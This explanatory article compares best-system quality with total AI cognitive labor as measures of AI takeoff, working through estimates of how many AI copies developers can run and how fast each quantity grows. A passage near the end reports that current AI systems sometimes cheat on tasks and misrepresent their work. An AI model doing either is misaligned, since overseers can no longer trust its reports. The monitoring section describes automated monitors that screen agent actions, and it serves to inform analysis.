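# Best-system quality and total AI cognitive labor as measures of AI takeoff

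## What is the difference between the best system's quality and total AI cognitive labor?

AI takeoff is the stretch of time in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to ability far beyond it. Much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom treats the speed of takeoff as a ratio: a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the optimization power that people and machines put into improving it, divided by its recalcitrance, meaning how hard it is to improve. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes from an online reading group on the book, reconstructs an argument on these lines in which a human-level system needs only minutes to years to reach "crossover", after which its own work drives most of its further improvement. (The writer of the notes doubts that the argument holds.)

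That ratio has one quantity, intelligence, on its left-hand side, but an AI company can end a year with more machine thinking available for two different reasons. It may have built a system that solves problems no earlier system could, or it may have found a way to run ten times as many copies of its existing system. Running more copies increases total AI cognitive labor without changing the quality of the best system. Building a better system raises the best system's quality, but total AI cognitive labor can fall if the new system is more expensive.

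### Models, copies and compute

A present-day AI model is a very large set of numbers. Developers produce these numbers by training, in which a computer adjusts them repeatedly to improve the model's output. The computation used for this is called training compute. Anyone who has the finished numbers can load them onto more chips to run another copy of the model, and the copies can work on unrelated tasks at the same time. The computation used to run them is called inference compute, and the amount available limits both how many copies can run and how long each can work on a task.

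In AI, "compute" usually means training compute, because more of it tends to produce a more capable model. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, instead uses inference compute, which a company needs to run automated researchers. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), write the number of copies as A × K / c, where A is the quality of the algorithms, K is inference compute and c is the compute that one copy needs. In this expression, better algorithms increase the number of copies without making any copy smarter. To get smarter copies, Whitfill and Wu have to add an assumption, in a footnote, that intelligence keeps rising without limit as effective training compute (raw compute adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms) rises. So even in theory, growth in the number of copies and growth in their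 quality need separate justifications.

### The two quantities

Best-system quality is how hard a problem the most capable AI system can solve, regardless of how many copies are running. Total AI cognitive labor is the work that all AI systems do together, measured in human-equivalents, meaning the number of human workers of a stated skill who would do the same work in the same time. For a single model, this labor is the product of three factors.

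W = N × s × q

Here N is the number of copies running at once. Serial speed, s, is how fast one copy completes sequential steps, relative to a human. Quality per copy, q, is how much work one copy would do at human speed, with the human reference worker set at 1. A thousand copies that run twice as fast as a human engineer and do equally good work give W = 2,000 engineers.

When several models run side by side, W is the sum of N × s × q over all of them, while the quality of the best system corresponds to the highest q among them. Running ten thousand more copies of an old model therefore raises W without changing the best system's quality. A single copy of a better model raises the highest q but adds little to W. Using q for both measures is a simplification, because a copy with q = 3 does three times the work of the reference human, which is not the same as solving problems three times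 as hard. It is also not obvious what "three times as hard" would mean.

MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), track total AI cognitive labor. They attribute its growth to smarter models, greater efficiency at a given level of performance, and more computing power for running models. Smarter models raise q. Efficiency and extra hardware raise N, or s if the developer uses the gain for speed. Chan, Winter and colleagues, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), describe the same factors, writing that each generation of AI will yield a larger, smarter and faster automated workforce. They expect this workforce to equal at least millions of top human researchers once AI reaches expert level at roughly today's running costs.

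### Why q is the hardest factor to measure

A developer can count the running copies of its model, and outsiders can estimate the number from hardware. Speed can be timed directly. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei notes that the AI systems of the time read a page in a couple of seconds and wrote one in perhaps 20 seconds, which he puts at 10 to 100 times human speed. He adds that larger models tend to run slower and newer chips faster, and that the two effects had roughly cancelled out.

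There is no such procedure for quality. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, compares intelligence with baking: a baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. It then considers the task of finding a fact on the internet quickly. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one, unless they found a clever way to divide the work. But nobody knows how to give the searcher ten times as much qualitative intelligence, or how that would affect the search. Tadepalli runs into the same problem in a formal model, where the level of AI technology "has no natural units" and historical data can identify certain ratios between the parameters but not the individual parameters.

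A model's ability also varies greatly from task to task. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have produced better solutions than human experts to one AI safety research problem, but that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. So q is above 1 for the first kind of work and close to zero for the second. A single figure for q therefore requires someone to choose a weight for each kind of task. Amodei uses "intelligence" as shorthand for a general problem-solving ability, but acknowledges in a footnote that researchers dispute whether a single such ability exists. The value of q also depends on the reference worker, since the same copy has a much higher q when compared with a first-year student than with a Nobel laureate.

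Any value of W is only as certain as its least certain factor. If q has stayed the same, a tenfold rise in N is fairly reliable evidence of how much W has grown. Comparing the W of two models of different quality is much less reliable, because the result depends on an exchange rate between them that is assumed in the formula.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom had already separated these factors in chapter 3 of *Superintelligence*. He defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best current human minds across many very general domains, and he distinguishes three forms it could take.

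Bostrom's speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but faster by something like several orders of magnitude. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed software copy of a human brain, running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The outside world would seem to it almost to stand still. In this form of superintelligence, s is extremely high, while N and q can both stay at 1.

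Collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. N. Bostrom's familiar examples of collective intelligence are firms, work teams and academic communities. They do well where people can split a problem into parts, solve the parts in parallel and check each solution independently, as in building a space shuttle or running a hamburger chain. None of these is powerful enough to qualify as superintelligent. As an example that might qualify, he imagines MegaEarth, a planet with present-day communication technology and a million times the population. If one scientist of Newton's or Einstein's caliber appears per 10 billion people, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. Because the definition compares a system with those that already exist, the threshold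 changes over time. World population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, and by the standards of that age present-day humanity comes close to a collective superintelligence.

Collective superintelligence doesn't match N exactly, because Bostrom allows a collective to improve through better organization as well as through more or better members, and W has no factor for organization. Ten thousand copies that repeat each other's work have the same W as ten thousand that coordinate well.

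Quality superintelligence is a system at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind, so it has an extremely high q. Bostrom admits that the concept is murky, since nobody has met a mind above the top of the human range, so he illustrates it with minds that lack common human abilities. Elephants, dolphins and chimpanzees lack complex language and can plan ahead only to a very limited degree. Neither slowness nor small numbers fully explains this, since some large animals probably have more raw computing power in their brains than humans do, and ants live in large, well-ordered societies. A quality superintelligence would surpass humans in quality of intelligence by at least as much as humans surpass elephants, dolphins and chimpanzees. Bostrom also considers people with narrow deficits, such as congenital amusia, the inability to hum or recognize simple tunes in someone whose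 mind is otherwise normal. If talents like musical ability depend on special circuitry, there may be other talents for which no human has the circuitry.

AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, uses the three forms to explain why a corporation is superintelligent only in a limited sense. A company can design every part of a smartphone, but no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute, because adding people raises N but not s. The article also suggests that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity where Einstein succeeded. This example is less certain than the operating system one because nobody can test it, and whether numbers can ever replace quality is a separate question.

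### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom argues that the three forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach, which covers everything a system could eventually bring about, including by first building a different kind of system. Any of the three could in time develop the technology for the other two. For example, a vast collective could do the research that produces a smarter mind, or its members could integrate so closely that they became such a mind. Bostrom adds that present-day humanity also has the same indirect reach, if it can eventually create some form of superintelligence. However, each of the three forms could build the others sooner than humans could build any of them starting from today.

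Bostrom finds no definite ranking of speed, numbers and quality by direct reach, meaning what a system can do as it is, because the answer depends on how fast the fast system is and how much smarter the smart one is. Other things equal, speed suits long chains of sequential steps, while numbers suit work that divides into parallel parts or calls for many perspectives. Quality would be the most capable form "in some vague sense", because it might solve problems that the others cannot. These problems have many interdependencies and no steps that anyone could verify separately. Bostrom compares them to writing *In Search of Lost Time*, which one genius can do but an office building full of hack writers probably cannot.

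It matters which quantity one measures, despite the equivalence of indirect reach. A large W would eventually lead to a better best system, and a better system would find ways to multiply, but the equivalence doesn't specify how long the conversion takes, and takeoff is a question about time. If a developer with a huge number of mediocre copies needs a month to turn their labor into a smarter model, the two quantities will rise nearly together, but if it needs ten years, they can stay far apart for most of the period anyone wants to track.

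### A country of geniuses

Amodei's widely used description of advanced AI in *Machines of Loving Grace* includes all three factors. He defines powerful AI as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, which is a claim about q. Millions of instances can run, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and they can work independently or together as human colleagues would. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If the reference worker is a Nobel laureate, q is at least 1, so one million copies give a W of at least ten million laureates at ten times human speed and at least a hundred million at a hundred times human speed.

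In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) returned to the image with a population of 50 million, each far more capable than any Nobel laureate. He also described AI systems that work hundreds of times faster than humans. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 he thought such AI could arrive within one to two years.

The definitions of the factors don't require a genius-level model and a large number of copies to arrive together. A developer could have a genius-level model that needed so much compute that only a handful of copies fitted in the datacenter, or it could run an enormous number of copies of a less capable model. Amodei expects both at once because the machines that trained the model become free when training ends and can then run copies of it. The number of copies still depends on how much inference compute each one needs.

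Even a country of this size would not speed up every project in proportion to its labor. W is an amount of labor, and Amodei points out that other inputs can be scarce when labor is plentiful. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. He lists experimental data and the speed of the physical world among the things that may run short, since cells in a dish don't grow faster for a smarter biologist.

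### Two ways to improve on 10,000 copies

An example with invented numbers shows how the two quantities can diverge. A developer runs 10,000 copies of a model with s = 5 and q = 1, so W is 50,000. The developer's hardware stays the same throughout.

Suppose its engineers first get the model to run on a tenth of the compute. The same hardware now runs 100,000 copies, and W rises tenfold to 500,000. The best system's quality hasn't changed, so each copy still can't solve the problems that the model couldn't solve before.

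Suppose instead that the developer trains a new model with q = 3 that runs at the same speed as the original but needs ten times as much hardware per copy. The best system's quality has tripled. If the new model replaces the old one, the hardware can run only 1,000 copies, and W falls by 70%, to 1,000 × 5 × 3 = 15,000.

| | Copies running | W | Highest q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 10,000 old | 50,000 | 1 |
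| Old model made ten times cheaper | 100,000 old | 500,000 | 1 |
| New model replaces the old one | 1,000 new | 15,000 | 3 |
| New model on a tenth of the hardware | 9,000 old, 100 new | 46,500 | 3 |

The developer does not have to replace the old model, however. It can divide the hardware between the two. If it runs the new model on a tenth of the hardware, W falls by 7% instead of 70%. If it runs a single copy of the new model in place of ten old ones, W is 49,965, and the best system is as good as if a thousand copies were running. A new model adds an option without removing any, so the largest W the developer could reach on fixed hardware cannot fall, and any fall in actual W results from how the developer chooses to use that hardware.

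The new model delivers only three tenths as much labor per unit of computation as the old one, because its quality is three times as high but it uses ten times as much computation. It would need q = 10 to match the old model. The developer should therefore keep using the old model for work it can do, and use the new one for work that the old copies cannot do at all. For the latter kind of work, the formula gives a misleading comparison. It assigns 50 units of labor to ten old copies and 15 to the new copy, although the old copies would leave the problem unsolved.

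Engineers may eventually reduce the computing power needed to run the new model to that of the original. If they do, 10,000 copies with q = 3 would give a W of 150,000, and both q and W would be three times their starting values. Until then, a developer that had moved a tenth of its hardware to the new model would see W fall by 7%, even though its best system had become three times as good.

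## How is total AI cognitive labor counted?

Outsiders seldom know how many copies of a model a company runs, or how fast or good they are, so they work from figures that companies disclose or journalists report, such as electric power, spending and messages sent. Analysts usually divide one quantity by another, such as the total computation available for running models by the computation one worker needs, or the text the models produce in a day by the text a person processes in a day. A company can also count its own agents, which are copies of a model that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools.

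### Dividing compute by the compute one worker needs

*Counting AGIs*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, estimates how many copies of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) its developer could run. An AGI is an AI system that can do on its own virtually anything a human professional can do.

Compute ÷ inference per AGI = AGI population

Compute here is the rate at which the developer's chips can calculate, in floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps) per second. Inference per AGI is how much of that compute one copy uses. Since developers rarely publish their total compute, the post infers it from the training run, assuming, as Amodei does, that the same chips will then run the model.

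One estimate it reviews, for OpenAI's GPT-4, is by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy. Davidson assumed the training run used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days, or 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A language model produces text in tokens, word fragments that average about three quarters of an English word, and each token takes roughly two FLOP for every parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up the model). Davidson put GPT-4 at about 500 billion parameters, so each token took 10¹² FLOP and the training chips could produce 3 million tokens a second. He counted ten tokens a second as one worker, which gives 300,000 workers.

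Other analysts divide the available compute by an estimate of the human brain's processing rate. A common estimate is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a hundred times what GPT-4 uses to generate ten tokens per second, so the same chips would support only 3,000 workers. A commenter under the post prefers 10¹⁴, which gives 30,000. Brain estimates may be a reasonable way to predict how much compute a human-level system might need when no such system exists, but they are a poor way to calculate how many copies of GPT-4 a set of chips can run, because GPT-4's compute per token depends on its own size.

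Davidson's 300,000 are copies of GPT-4 writing at a worker's pace, but GPT-4 could not do most of a worker's job. For an AGI, the analyst also has to guess how much compute a model nobody has built will use per token. Davidson assumed that each new generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data. Training then takes a hundred times as much compute, but generating a token takes only ten times as much, so the population grows tenfold per generation, to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, assumed instead that efficiency gains would keep compute per token flat, and expected perhaps 100 million human-equivalents at the time of AGI.

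### How much compute a developer has

Inferring compute from a single training run misses any chips that the developer was using for something else. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, estimates a developer's whole supply of compute. For OpenAI, the estimate starts from electricity. OpenAI disclosed that its computing capacity was about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

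Epoch AI first adjusts OpenAI's latest power figure for rounding, and for a 10% chance that OpenAI meant the power of entire data centers and not just of the computing equipment in them. It then assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, with a delay of half a quarter to two quarters between sale and use. Because each type of chip has a known power draw, Epoch AI can use this mix to convert megawatts into numbers of chips. Finally, it converts each chip into H100-equivalents by comparing its 8-bit operations per second with those of Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

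The mix of chips matters because newer chips do more computation per watt. An H100 with its share of server equipment draws about 1,450 watts. Nvidia's later GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100s. A megawatt can therefore power about 690 H100s, or enough GB200s to equal about 1,210 H100s.

For the end of 2025, the procedure gives an estimate of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI's separate calculation, based on OpenAI's reported spending of $16.3 billion on rented computing in 2025, gives 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending-based estimate is 506,000 and the power-based estimate is 384,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for Anthropic is 1.19 million, but the evidence is weaker because the main input is a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic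 had 1.4 gigawatts.

The count also depends on whose chips are included. A commenter on *Counting AGIs* objects to counting only the developer's own, because a company whose AI could do any remote job would turn computing power directly into revenue. It could therefore outbid every other customer of the cloud providers, and copies of its AI would soon occupy most of the world's chips. The post's defenders reply that long-term contracts would tie up part of that capacity and that nobody knows how fast the developer could expand. The choice of chips probably affects the count less than the choice of how to measure one worker. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, between seven and eight times what OpenAI was using. Including chips from Google and Amazon would raise that multiple somewhat, but it would probably stay well below the hundredfold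 difference between using GPT-4 and using the brain as the measure of one worker.

### Dividing tokens by the tokens in a human working day

In October 2025, Denain, Ho and Sevilla of Epoch AI published *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* They asked how many people OpenAI's hardware, running GPT-5, could match on tasks that its models could already do.

One of two estimates of OpenAI's daily token output is based on its hardware. It assumes, from reporting, that OpenAI has 1.1 million H100-equivalents and uses 44% of them, or about 480,000, to run models. At 5% to 30% of their rated speed, these chips perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably uses between 50 and 300 billion parameters for each token, which takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP, so OpenAI could generate roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

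The other method starts from usage. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens per message, and adding a quarter for businesses that call the models from their own software, the total is 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion. For comparison, Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens a month in July 2025, or about 33 trillion a day.

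The divisor is harder to estimate because people don't think in tokens. Epoch AI started from a human thinking speed of 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. This calculation treats a token of human thought as worth one token from GPT-5.

For a second divisor, the post used software tasks from METR, which measures how long such tasks take people and whether AI systems can complete them. GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day then corresponds to 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives a result of 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

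The combined median is 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million employees. The median is close to the middle of the METR range on a logarithmic scale, so the figure of 80 million seems mainly to have raised the upper end of the interval. This weighting is sensible because only a divisor based on finished tasks captures changes in how much each token accomplishes. If a new model writes twice as many tokens to finish the same job, each token accomplishes half as much.

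The answer depends on the estimate of OpenAI's hardware. With the later estimate and everything else unchanged, the median rises from 7 million to about 13 million, assuming tokens rise in proportion to compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that in 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between running models and research and development. Half of the later estimate of 1.74 million is 870,000, which is 1.8 times the 480,000 in the original estimate. Much of that increase is due to timing, since the later estimate is for December and OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled over the year.

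The table shows this change alongside others, each made separately. In the rows with a new number of tokens per worker-day, the result is 19 trillion divided by that number.

| Input changed | Value used | Digital workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Original median | 7 million |
| Chips running models | 870,000 instead of 480,000 | 13 million |
| Tokens per worker-day | 240,000, from human thinking speed | 80 million |
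| Tokens per worker-day | 800,000, low end of METR tasks | 24 million |
| Tokens per worker-day | 8 million, high end of METR tasks | 2.4 million |
| Compute per worker | 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, from the brain | 100,000 |

The three values for a day's work differ by a factor of 33, so changing the definition has a much larger effect than nearly doubling the number of chips. Counting by the brain's processing gives about a seventieth of the median. (The post describes that gap as 500-fold, which doesn't match its own numbers.) Better information about data centers would therefore do little to narrow the interval. A record of how many tokens models use on many kinds of finished work, along with the time people need for the same work, would narrow it.

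### Twenty million researchers, on one condition

Chan and colleagues apply this method to AI research, so their result is not an independent check on Epoch AI's. They divide OpenAI's output, rounded to 10¹³ tokens a day, by 500,000 tokens, the average that models wrote in runs of up to eight hours on a benchmark of AI research tasks. This gives 20 million researchers. Allowing for the divisor to be ten times too high or too low, they get a range of 2 to 200 million. They report the low end in their main text as "at least millions" of top human researchers.

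The 20 million figure depends on both of Chan and colleagues' assumptions, that AI has expert-level ability and that it costs roughly as much to run as it does today. The 500,000 tokens is the amount existing models wrote during a run, whether or not they accomplished as much as a top researcher would in a day. Chan and colleagues assume expert-level ability, so the 20 million describes a possible future workforce running on present hardware.

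The compute half of the condition could also fail. An expert-level model might be much larger than today's models or need to reason for much longer. If a day of research took ten times the compute, the 20 million would become 2 million. At a hundred times, it would be 200,000, still far more than the thousands of researchers that Chan and colleagues say frontier companies employ. The two workforces would be about the same size only if a day of research took several thousand times today's compute. Chan and colleagues' conclusion that an automated workforce would outnumber the human one is thus much safer than any particular estimate of its size.

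All of these figures are based on OpenAI's entire inference compute, which is actually used to serve customers. If a company gave a tenth of that compute to research, it would have a tenth as many researchers.

### Counting the agents that are running

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published a direct count of AI agents at work. About 30,000 were doing research and engineering at any one time in August, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the figure covers Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

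A much larger number comes from a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025. The supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), projected that by the end of 2027 a leading AI company could run about 1 million copies of a superintelligent system at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its compute. That is 33 times as many copies as Anthropic counted, for a date 16 months later. The ratio of copies does not measure how close Anthropic was to the projected scenario.

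Counting speed makes the gap in labor larger. Dean equates 50 times human speed with 500 words a second, which implies that a human thinks at ten words a second. At that speed, the million copies do the work of 50 million people even if each is no smarter than a person, and in the scenario they are far smarter. Anthropic's count doesn't include its agents' speed or the quality of their work. The forecast's detailed table gives lower figures than its headline, with 600,000 copies running at 430 tokens a second in the last quarter of 2027. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 32 times human speed, or 19 million human-equivalents before any adjustment for quality.

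The number of copies that a given amount of hardware can run also varies. Dean works out the options for 1,000 of the specialized chips he expects in 2027, running a model with 10 trillion parameters. If every chip holds the whole model and works on 440 tasks at once, there are 440,000 copies, each producing 45 tokens a second. If each group of ten chips shares one model and works on ten tasks at once, there are 1,000 copies, each producing 1,350 tokens a second.

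The slow arrangement produces about 20 million tokens a second in total, and the fast one 1.35 million. The difference arises because a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to write each token, and when it works on many tasks together, one reading serves them all. By switching from the fast arrangement to the slow one, a developer could run 440 times as many copies on the same chips, but its total output would rise only about 15-fold.

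The two numbers also describe different amounts of hardware. Dean allots about 1 million H100-equivalents to running automated researchers at the end of 2027, nearly as much as Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's total compute at the end of 2025. The forecast of total compute has been close so far. It projected that the leading company would have an average of 1 million H100-equivalents during 2025, and the midpoint of Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI at the start and end of that year is 1.06 million. But hardware is the most reliable part of the forecast, and the million copies also depend on the scenario's assumption that during 2027 the best model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion while improving from the level of a median human researcher to superintelligence.

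Finally, the million is the number of agents a company could run, while the 30,000 is the number Anthropic did run on one platform. Anthropic may also have run agents elsewhere, and may have had the hardware to run more.

An agent is not a human-equivalent either. At 100 tokens a second, a speed Dean uses for 2024 models, an agent working without a break would produce 8.6 million tokens in 24 hours. That is 17 researcher-days of work by Chan and colleagues' divisor, or about one by the high end of the METR tasks. At that speed, 30,000 agents would be equivalent to between 32,000 and 520,000 people, provided they never paused and could do the work at all.

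The agents probably did pause. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring system analyzed more than 1 billion agent decisions in August. If those decisions all came from the 30,000 agents, each agent made one about every 80 seconds and spent the rest of the time reasoning, writing or waiting. The monitoring may well have covered other agents too, in which case the interval was longer.

### What the counts get wrong

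The 7 million workers in Epoch AI's estimate can do only what GPT-5 can do, and most jobs include tasks that current AI systems fail at however much inference compute they use. If a model can do four fifths of the tasks in a job, running ten times as many copies doesn't finish the last fifth. A count in human-equivalents can also understate what AI does, because future systems may do things that no number of people could. Epoch AI therefore expects the count to become more meaningful as AI takes over more tasks, at least as a lower bound on economic impact.

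Unreliable work inflates a count based on tokens. If a model completes half of the tasks it attempts, and its failures use as many tokens as its successes, then each finished task takes twice the tokens of a single attempt, and the true workforce is half of what a count of attempts would imply. Even this correction assumes that someone can identify the failures without effort. Chan and colleagues note that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done, so a person may have to redo part of the work to check it. They also cite a 2026 study by Whitfill, Wu, Becker and Rush, which found that many AI-written code changes that pass a standard benchmark's tests would not be accepted into the real software project. An analyst who counts successes from a benchmark will miss these failures.

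Idle copies are the main distortion in a count of agents. An agent waiting for a program to finish or a person to reply still counts as one running agent, but it produces no tokens. Token counts can also overstate labor. Most of the 19 trillion tokens in Epoch AI's estimate went into ChatGPT's answers to users, and some of those answers replaced no work that anybody would have paid for. Epoch AI's figure of 7 million workers is the workforce that OpenAI's hardware could supply if all those tokens went into jobs.

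When a person supervises an AI, it can be unclear whose work the output is. Epoch AI's scale of automation runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. According to Mint, Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, meaning that Claude, its AI model, could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. None was at AL5 and more than 90% was at AL3 or above, so roughly two thirds was at AL3, where the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. The output of an agent at AL3 includes a person's judgment, so an analyst who counts all of it as the agent's and then adds the company's human staff counts the supervisor's hours twice.

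People can also supervise only a limited number of agents. Epoch AI put the total staff of all the frontier AI companies in 2025 at around 10,000. Even if all of them had worked at Anthropic, each would have had three agents running at any moment. AI systems therefore do most of the checking. Mint reports that an automated monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out, and that a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human. The monitors are also running copies, but they do no research. In Dean's forecast for the end of 2027, monitoring takes 4% of the company's compute, compared with 6% for the automated researchers. Some of that monitoring covers customers' use, but counting every running copy would still overstate the research workforce considerably.

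The assumed speed of human thought can also change the result by a large factor. Dean assumes that a person thinks at ten words a second, or about 13 tokens. Epoch AI assumes 380 words a minute, a little over 8 tokens a second. Aschenbrenner assumes an inner monologue of 100 tokens a minute, which is under 2 a second. A datacenter that counts as a million humans at Dean's rate would count as 8 million at Aschenbrenner's.

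The count also depends on working hours. Davidson compared machine and human output at a given moment, while Epoch AI divided 24 hours of machine output by a human's output in an eight-hour day, which triples the number of workers. Davidson's 300,000 workers would be 900,000 by Epoch AI's method.

The humans used for comparison also differ in skill. Chan and colleagues count top researchers, while Epoch AI's METR divisor is based on how long human coders take to complete software tasks, so the 20 million and the 7 million are not in the same unit. Using the same human and the same set of tasks each year avoids much of this problem, because a constant error in the divisor cancels out of the ratio between years. The growth of total AI cognitive labor is therefore easier to estimate than its level.

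## How fast does each quantity grow, and why do the rates differ?

Total AI cognitive labor has a natural zero, since a company running no copies of a model has none of it. Doubling the copies of the same model doubles the labor. The usual scores for the best system have no natural zero. Epoch AI combines results from nearly 40 benchmarks, which are standardized tests for AI models, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It set the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. A model that scores 14 points more than GPT-5 is 9% higher on this scale. If Epoch AI had chosen 30 and 50 instead, the same model would be 28% higher. Percentage growth in the ECI is therefore not meaningful, just as it isn't for temperatures in Celsius, because it depends on where the scale's zero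 was placed.

An analyst has to decide how many extra copies a given rise in quality is worth before comparing the two growth rates, and this choice can reverse which one is faster. One option is to measure quality by METR's time horizon, the task length, measured in the time a skilled person needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. This scale has a zero. Tadepalli uses a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, or 1.93 log points a year, which is about sevenfold annual growth. (One log point is a multiplication by 2.72, and log points can be added where growth factors would be multiplied.) The number of copies grows by about 2.4 log points a year, as calculated below, so it grows faster than quality on this measure.

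Tadepalli also converts the time horizon into the share of AI research work that only people can do. Assuming a particular distribution of research task lengths, each doubling of the horizon removes about 60% of the remaining human-only work. That share then shrinks by 2.5 log points a year, slightly faster than the number of copies grows, although the underlying trend is the same. Neither conversion is obviously right. A model with twice the time horizon isn't necessarily twice as good, and Tadepalli's range for the distribution of task lengths gives a second rate between 1.0 and 3.6.

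Comparing each quantity with its own past avoids converting one into the other. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Growth slowed, however, in the supply of new hardware, which helps determine how many copies can run. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity that chipmakers added each quarter grew roughly sixfold a year in 2023 but only about 2.5-fold a year from 2024.

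### How fast the best system improves

Epoch AI later estimated that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. That yearly gain is 70% of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The record rose from 136.6 for OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

Individual scores are less certain than the trend. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5's score runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which equals more than five months of progress at the current rate. A release that beats the previous record by a point or two is therefore weak evidence that the best system's quality has jumped.

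The period starts in September 2024 because OpenAI released its first reasoning models that month, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. The best non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year. Writing out the steps takes extra inference compute, so part of the faster rise in quality came from a change that reduces how many tasks the same chips can finish.

### How fast the number of copies grows

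At a fixed level of quality, the number of copies depends on how much computing capacity exists and how much of it each copy needs. Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. That rate is an average over a period that includes the boom of 2023. If quarterly additions continue to grow 2.5-fold a year, growth in total capacity will gradually slow to about 2.5-fold a year too.

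In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated how quickly the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated each model's cost by multiplying its price per token, taken from price lists saved in the Internet Archive, by the number of tokens it used to complete the benchmark. They left out any model that was both more expensive and less accurate than an earlier one. The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics problems. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, it fell 4.7-fold a year, but there were so few models that the data are also consistent with no decline.

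An earlier Epoch AI analysis by Cottier and colleagues found that prices per token fell 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues got lower figures partly because they also counted how many tokens each model used. A new model may cost less per token than an old one but use so many more tokens that its answers cost nearly as much.

Even these lower figures overstate the growth in inference efficiency, because prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept smaller profit margins. To limit the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many companies compete to run these models, so their prices should stay close to cost. Open-weight prices on GPQA Diamond fell 4.6-fold a year. After removing a 30% annual fall in hardware costs, they estimated that efficiency grew 3.2-fold a year, with a 90%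 interval from 1.5 to 6.8. Tadepalli uses this figure, equivalent to 1.17 log points, as the main estimate of efficiency growth. Pooling it with three estimates of training efficiency lowers the estimate to 0.92 log points, or 2.5-fold.

Multiplying the 3.3-fold annual growth in capacity by the 3.2-fold gain in efficiency gives 10.6, so the world's chips can run about ten times as many copies each year at unchanged quality. The uncertainty in efficiency alone gives a range of 5 to 22 times. The calculation uses the efficiency figure without hardware gains because Epoch AI's estimate of capacity already includes them. If capacity grows only 2.5-fold, the chips can run about eight times as many copies.

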